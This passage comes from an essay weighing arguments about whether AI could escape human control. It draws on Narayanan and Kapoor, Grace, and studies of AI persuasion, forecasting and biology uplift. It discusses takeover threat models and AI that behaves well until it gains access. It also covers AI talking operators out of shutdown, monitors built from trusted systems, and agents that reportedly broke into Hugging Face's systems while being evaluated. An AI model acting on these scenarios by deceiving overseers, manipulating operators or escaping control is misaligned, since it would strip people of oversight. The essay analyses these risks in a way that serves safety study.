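Despite these gaps, other people can discover that a claim about a named capability is wrong. OpenAI said it was reporting Astra's two new V8 flaws to the software's maintainers. If they found that the flaws weren't real, OpenAI's case for the Critical level would be weaker. The claim that Astra is more intelligent than a person would be hard to test this way, because people would first have to agree on what it meant.

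Much of the evidence is still unavailable to outsiders. The company that profits from a model also chooses most of the tests, runs them and interprets the results. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it would let government agencies and some safety organisations test the model too. Outside testing is a better check than publishing selected results.

Crossing a threshold is good evidence that a model has a dangerous skill, but staying below one is weaker evidence that it is safe. Astra's break-in to a protected browser shows that it can do this. Opus 5.5 may have fallen short of CB-2 because it lacks the ability, or because the testers failed to bring it out. A result below the threshold is especially weak evidence of safety if the list leaves out persuasion or considers each skill alone.

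Crossing a threshold also doesn't guarantee a fixed response. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, the 2025 framework allows OpenAI to reduce its own safeguards without changing the threshold. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the other developer.

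## Showing how capability could become power over people

A model that crosses a capability threshold can do something dangerous, but it may still have no power over anyone. Astra took over a well-protected computer in a test, yet OpenAI still decided who could use Astra, what it could connect to and whether it ran. Anyone who argues that people could lose control of AI therefore has to explain how a system that can do certain tasks could become one that people can't stop.

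Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine this step in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They agree with critics of the single scale that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to rank species by it. But their main complaint is that people should study power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, instead of intelligence. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

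### Keeping a capable system from gaining power

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps: more capable AI systems may gain more power, and more powerful systems may then escape human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, and they consider it irrelevant whether those capabilities are humanlike or superhuman. Their optimism therefore depends on society preventing capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, not on AI progress stopping.

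Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that chooses drug doses better than any of its doctors. The hospital could let the system suggest doses, let it set them within narrow limits, or let it control the pumps directly. The system has the same capability in all three cases, but very different amounts of power over patients.

Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations usually hand over such power slowly because they have seen what happens when they do it too quickly. They cite a tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because engineers had to make each stage safe before they could test the next one on real roads.

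Engineers also have many ways to limit a system they don't fully trust. They can give it access only to what it needs for its task, monitor it for unusual behaviour, make its actions reversible, or have a simpler and more reliable AI system supervise it. After the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. This example only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the regulators acted after the crash. They had that chance because markets recovered, but nobody could learn from a failure that permanently ended human control.

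Narayanan and Kapoor also apply this reasoning to the paperclip machine, imagining a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of anything important. They would catch this robot early because it doesn't hide its behavior. A system that understood the tests could behave well until it had enough access to act freely, and granting access gradually would give little protection against that. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", since developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect it. It is still unclear whether detection will keep ahead of deception.

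They also exclude military AI from their analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. This is a large omission, since an army might directly give a system power over people, in secret and under pressure from a rival.

### The same terms and the opposite conclusion

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the opposing view as the belief that nobody can keep an arbitrarily capable system from gaining dangerous power. On this view, the only protection is alignment, which means making sure powerful systems don't act against human interests. Russell's argument about the off switch lends some support to this view.

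Both sides can state their positions without the word "intelligence". They can agree that capabilities will keep rising and that power is what matters, yet still recommend nearly opposite policies.

| | Normal technology | Superintelligence view |
|---|---|---|
| Can society keep very capable systems from gaining dangerous power? | Yes, mostly by controlling how people use them | No |
| Main protection | Limited access, monitoring and the ability to recover from failures | Systems whose aims match ours |
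| Who should have powerful AI? | Many people and organisations, so that none becomes too powerful | A few, under central control |

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work, because a measure that helps in one case can do harm in the other. If AI is a normal technology, publishing powerful models lets more people find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. But if a sufficiently capable model can escape control, publishing it means anyone could let it escape.

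Replacing "intelligence" with "capability" and "power" therefore identifies what the two sides disagree about without favouring either. They have to find out whether institutions can withhold power from a machine that is very good at certain tasks, which they can do without deciding whether it is smarter than a person. The answer may differ between a hospital, a bank and an army.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) think that, besides capability, a system would need several things to cause a catastrophe on its own: some autonomy, access to the outside world, the ability to keep operating over time, skill at strategy and weak safeguards around it. For example, a system that can write perfect fraudulent emails but can't send them lacks access. They warn that evidence for one of these conditions doesn't automatically support the others.

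They also describe a "capability–control gap", which is AI's capabilities minus society's ability to control it. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so putting numbers into the formula would bring back the single scale. The phrase is still a useful reminder that the danger depends on safeguards as much as on AI's capabilities.

People could also lose control without an attack. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people delegating more and more decisions until they can no longer realistically take them back. This is a problem for the normal-technology view, which relies on organisations to grant power carefully. Each grant could be sensible on its own, as when a hospital lets a system with a good record set slightly larger doses, but together the grants could become very hard to reverse.

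### Comparing a machine with a person, an institution or humanity

"Beyond human control" can mean beyond the control of one operator, one company or everyone on Earth. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the usual argument compares machines with a single person when it should compare them with a society.

She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what earlier people discovered and from how easily millions of people now coordinate. So a machine that was only as smart as a person, without access to either, would be about as powerful as Alice.

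A machine that outdid any one person might still be no match for a large organisation, even if it had full access to modern knowledge. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years. Grace points out that adding the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann did not make the work quick.

However, some tasks don't get much easier when more people work on them. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, alone or together. The first machine to solve one then overtakes the best mathematician and all of humanity at once. So whether to compare a machine with the best person or with humanity as a whole depends partly on whether people can divide the task among themselves.

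| The machine outperforms | What this would suggest | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One person | It could replace or outwit an individual | Whether a group could stop it |
| One person using AI | It gains little from human help | Whether the person's AI would help against the machine |
| An institution | It could compete with a company, a laboratory or a government | Whether other institutions could unite against it |
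| All humanity | Nobody could stop it by being better at the task | Whether it has the access and the aims to use its ability |

Carlsmith's definition of advanced capabilities uses the first comparison, since it requires a system to outperform the best people at tasks that bring power. Critch and Krueger use the last when they define prepotence. Passing the last test would be the most convincing evidence of danger, but it is also the hardest to pass, and a machine might gain control without passing it because people rarely act as one group. Some might not notice the danger, and others might profit from it.

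Grace adds that a person's power depends on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or elect them president. People could refuse to do any of this for machines. When an AI system writes advertisements, the payment normally goes to its owner, so the work adds to the owner's power instead of the machine's.

### Are people with AI a match for AI alone?

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which a machine is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They admit chess is an exception, because a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than follow its advice. But they attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep people in charge of the whole system.

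Grace makes a similar point about tools. An AI system that produced art on its own would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with image generators in late 2022. She thinks independent systems might keep some advantages, such as being able to consider the final goal at every step, or using their own skills more smoothly than a person uses a tool. For example, someone who multiplies quickly in their head may buy cheaper groceries than someone who has to get out a calculator, though getting out the calculator is no trouble for one large financial decision.

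The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that evolution did not select our ancestors for winning forecasting contests, so he sees no reason to think people have reached the limit of what is possible. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant biological ability. People improve through training, data and tools, including AI, so better AI can improve human performance as well as AI performance.

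That answers Alexander, but it creates another difficulty. If every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people, people can hardly fall behind, however capable AI becomes. Suppose a security expert finds 5 flaws in a computer network in a week, an AI system finds 50, and the two together find 52. The expert with AI beats AI alone, but would find only 5 flaws if the system withheld its results.

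For most jobs this doesn't matter, because the tool does what its user wants. But an argument about losing control can't assume that the system will cooperate, since that is the point in dispute. A better comparison is between the system people don't trust and people using other AI systems that they do trust. Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that simpler systems could supervise more capable ones fits this comparison. If a trusted system finds 45 of the 50 flaws, the expert can repair most of them before the other system exploits them. If it finds only 10, the expert has a serious problem. The trusted system also has to differ enough from the one it supervises, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, institutions that depend on the same models may all fail together.

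Being useful doesn't guarantee that people stay in charge, either. In the example, the expert finds only two flaws that the machine misses, so a company in a hurry might stop paying for the expert. Narayanan and Kapoor see this risk too. They expect that if a person has to approve every action, either the person will start approving actions without really checking them or a less safe competitor will win.

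### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 bonus

Based on their view, Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think trained people already come close to the best possible performance at both tasks. Persuasion matters a great deal for control, because a system that could talk its operators out of switching it off wouldn't need to defeat any technical safeguards.

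The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

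| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead uses only the AI's results from the study in which the coached debaters took part. The others use its average over three studies.)

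The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did an average of eight hours of paid research beforehand and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching reduced the AI's lead but didn't remove it.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, and it then tied with the coached debaters. Normally it replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers think its advantage came from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation. Speed seems to explain most of the advantage here, although Narayanan and Kapoor had expected speed to be irrelevant in most areas.

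In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with an AI. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Giving money away is against a person's self-interest in a narrow financial sense, but many people want to help children, and giving a few pence is a cheap way to do it. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had rejected this kind of evidence from a test in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because the cost was small and people often donate voluntarily. By that standard, the £1 donations don't refute their prediction. To refute it, an experiment would have to show an AI getting people to give up something they clearly wanted to keep, for no purpose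 of their own, which would be hard to do ethically.

However, the prediction may be about the wrong kind of persuasion. An engineer might leave a dangerous system running because she believes it when it tells her that an alarm was false, without acting against her interests as she sees them. Most victims of fraud think they are making a good investment. So it matters more whether a system can change what people believe, and the first three experiments measured something closer to that. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the partner had made things up.

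The experiments differ greatly from the situation of an engineer at a control panel. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text about matters in which they had little at stake. An engineer has colleagues and written procedures, and may have been warned about the system. The effects also faded. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. This fading is reassuring about elections, but less so about a decision that an engineer makes once and can't undo.

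The results also don't show that AI outperforms people who use AI. The researchers turned off copying and pasting so that the human persuaders couldn't use AI-generated text. If they had allowed it, a canvasser could have matched the AI by pasting in its messages, but then the AI would have been doing the persuading. A more useful experiment for the argument about control would give AI to the listeners. An engineer with a trustworthy assistant that checked each claim might be much harder to mislead, but the researchers didn't test this.

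Grace imagined a world in which AI systems own nothing, can't vote and aren't paid, but speak so movingly that some people want to give them power anyway. The findings of Hackenburg and colleagues make this easier to take seriously. They also point out that persuasive AI could give more power to those who already have a lot, such as campaigns that can afford the best systems or companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

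### Forecasting against a trained team

Narayanan and Kapoor based their prediction about forecasting on "irreducible error", the part of an outcome that nobody can predict. For example, no amount of skill lets anyone call a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time. If trained forecasters are already close to such a limit on elections and wars, AI could match them but not far exceed them.

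In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), an online forecasting platform, announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. A tournament then under way turned out much closer than earlier ones. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of leading AI forecasting programs, or bots, into another, then compared the two on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. They had scored about −20 in the second quarter of 2025.

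As a team, the professionals were slightly ahead of the bots, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The gap between individuals was much wider, with nine of the ten professionals beating every bot.

A few months later, on 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, ahead of hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI models took the top two places.

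This is impressive, but it doesn't test the prediction as well as the earlier tournament did, because the Cup ranks entrants separately and Narayanan and Kapoor had trained teams particularly in mind. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen compares such cups to exhibition matches and doesn't think they show that AI equals the best people. Live contests are still better evidence than tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that information about what happened can leak into those tests, so an AI may appear to predict something it has already read about.

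For now, the results fit the prediction, because AI has roughly caught up with trained teams but hasn't clearly passed them. But the results would look the same if AI were on its way to far surpassing those teams. Narayanan and Kapoor were probably right about the limit if the bots' scores level off near zero over the next few tournaments, and wrong if the scores keep rising. The questions also covered far more than geopolitics, including how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

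A purely human side for this comparison will become harder to find. Telling the Future notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and add to their own analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed their human teams "simple automated tools", which presumably don't include a machine that can produce the whole forecast.

Skill at ordinary forecasting questions may also not be enough for planning. A system that wanted to avoid being switched off would have to predict what its operators would do if it copied a file and if it didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the evidence on conditional questions like these as much weaker. About a year earlier, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts there still thought AI was behind the best human forecasters on conditional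 questions, although they expected it to improve gradually.

Forecasting can already bring power in the form of money. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports another founder's claim that his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Some of this may be luck, since people who lose money this way are less likely to talk about it. The profits went to the people who ran the AI systems, as Grace would expect.

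### Novices in a laboratory

A machine's capability may also fail to have the expected effect. Language models score well on biology tests, which has raised the fear that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) seems to support this fear. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks done at a computer from about 5% to over 17%.

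In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and leading AI models without their usual safety filters, while the rest could use only the internet.

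Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

AI may still have made a difference. Only nine people finished, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The group with AI also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Companies have released much better models since then, and people may have become better at using them.

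Even so, a company that looked only at the computer-based results would have expected a larger effect. A model can describe how to handle living cells, but a novice still needs the manual skill to do it without contaminating them. The trial also tested whether AI gives power to people, not whether a machine gains power of its own. Work done entirely on computers does not require that manual skill, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while the agents were still being evaluated.

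### Would the same argument condemn corporations?

Grace's last objection is that the argument proves too much. She rewrites it with "corporation" in place of "AI system" and finds that most of it still works. A large corporation can do things far beyond any individual. It pursues goals such as profit that don't fully match what people want, and nobody knows how to give it exactly the right ones. It also seeks power. By the same reasoning, we should expect corporations to take control of the future, but most people regard them as a serious problem that governments can manage.

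She expects defenders to answer that corporations are made of people, who can restrain them, or that corporations aren't smart or coherent enough to take over. She accepts that one of these may be the real difference between corporations and AI systems. If so, the original argument has to include it, because "more capable than a person and badly motivated" describes both.

The restated argument can do this by including properties that machines might have and corporations lack, such as speed and ease of copying. A company usually can't decide faster than its managers can read and meet, while the AI in the persuasion experiments answered in under a second. A company that wants to double its staff of 1,000 experienced engineers has to find and train 1,000 more people, but a developer with enough computing power could start another 1,000 copies of a capable model almost at once.

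Machines might also coordinate better than people. People in a company have their own interests, and can resign, refuse an order or warn the police. Copies of one model share the same training, so they might be less likely to work against one another, although they would also make the same mistakes. Grace guesses that superhuman AI would be unusually good at coordinating and at absorbing human knowledge.

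These differences make the comparison with corporations less reassuring, but they don't show that machines would win. Copies of an AI system need chips and electricity, which people own. AI systems also can't hold property, sign contracts or go to court in their own name, as corporations can. People have a mixed record of restraining corporations. The East India Company ruled much of India with its own army until the British government took over in 1858.

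The two cases may also become harder to separate. If a company replaces most of its staff with AI systems, it keeps its property and legal rights but loses many of the employees who could have refused an order. It can also act faster than the officials who supervise it. An AI system inside such a company might have a great deal of power without taking it, because the company's owners gave it that power.
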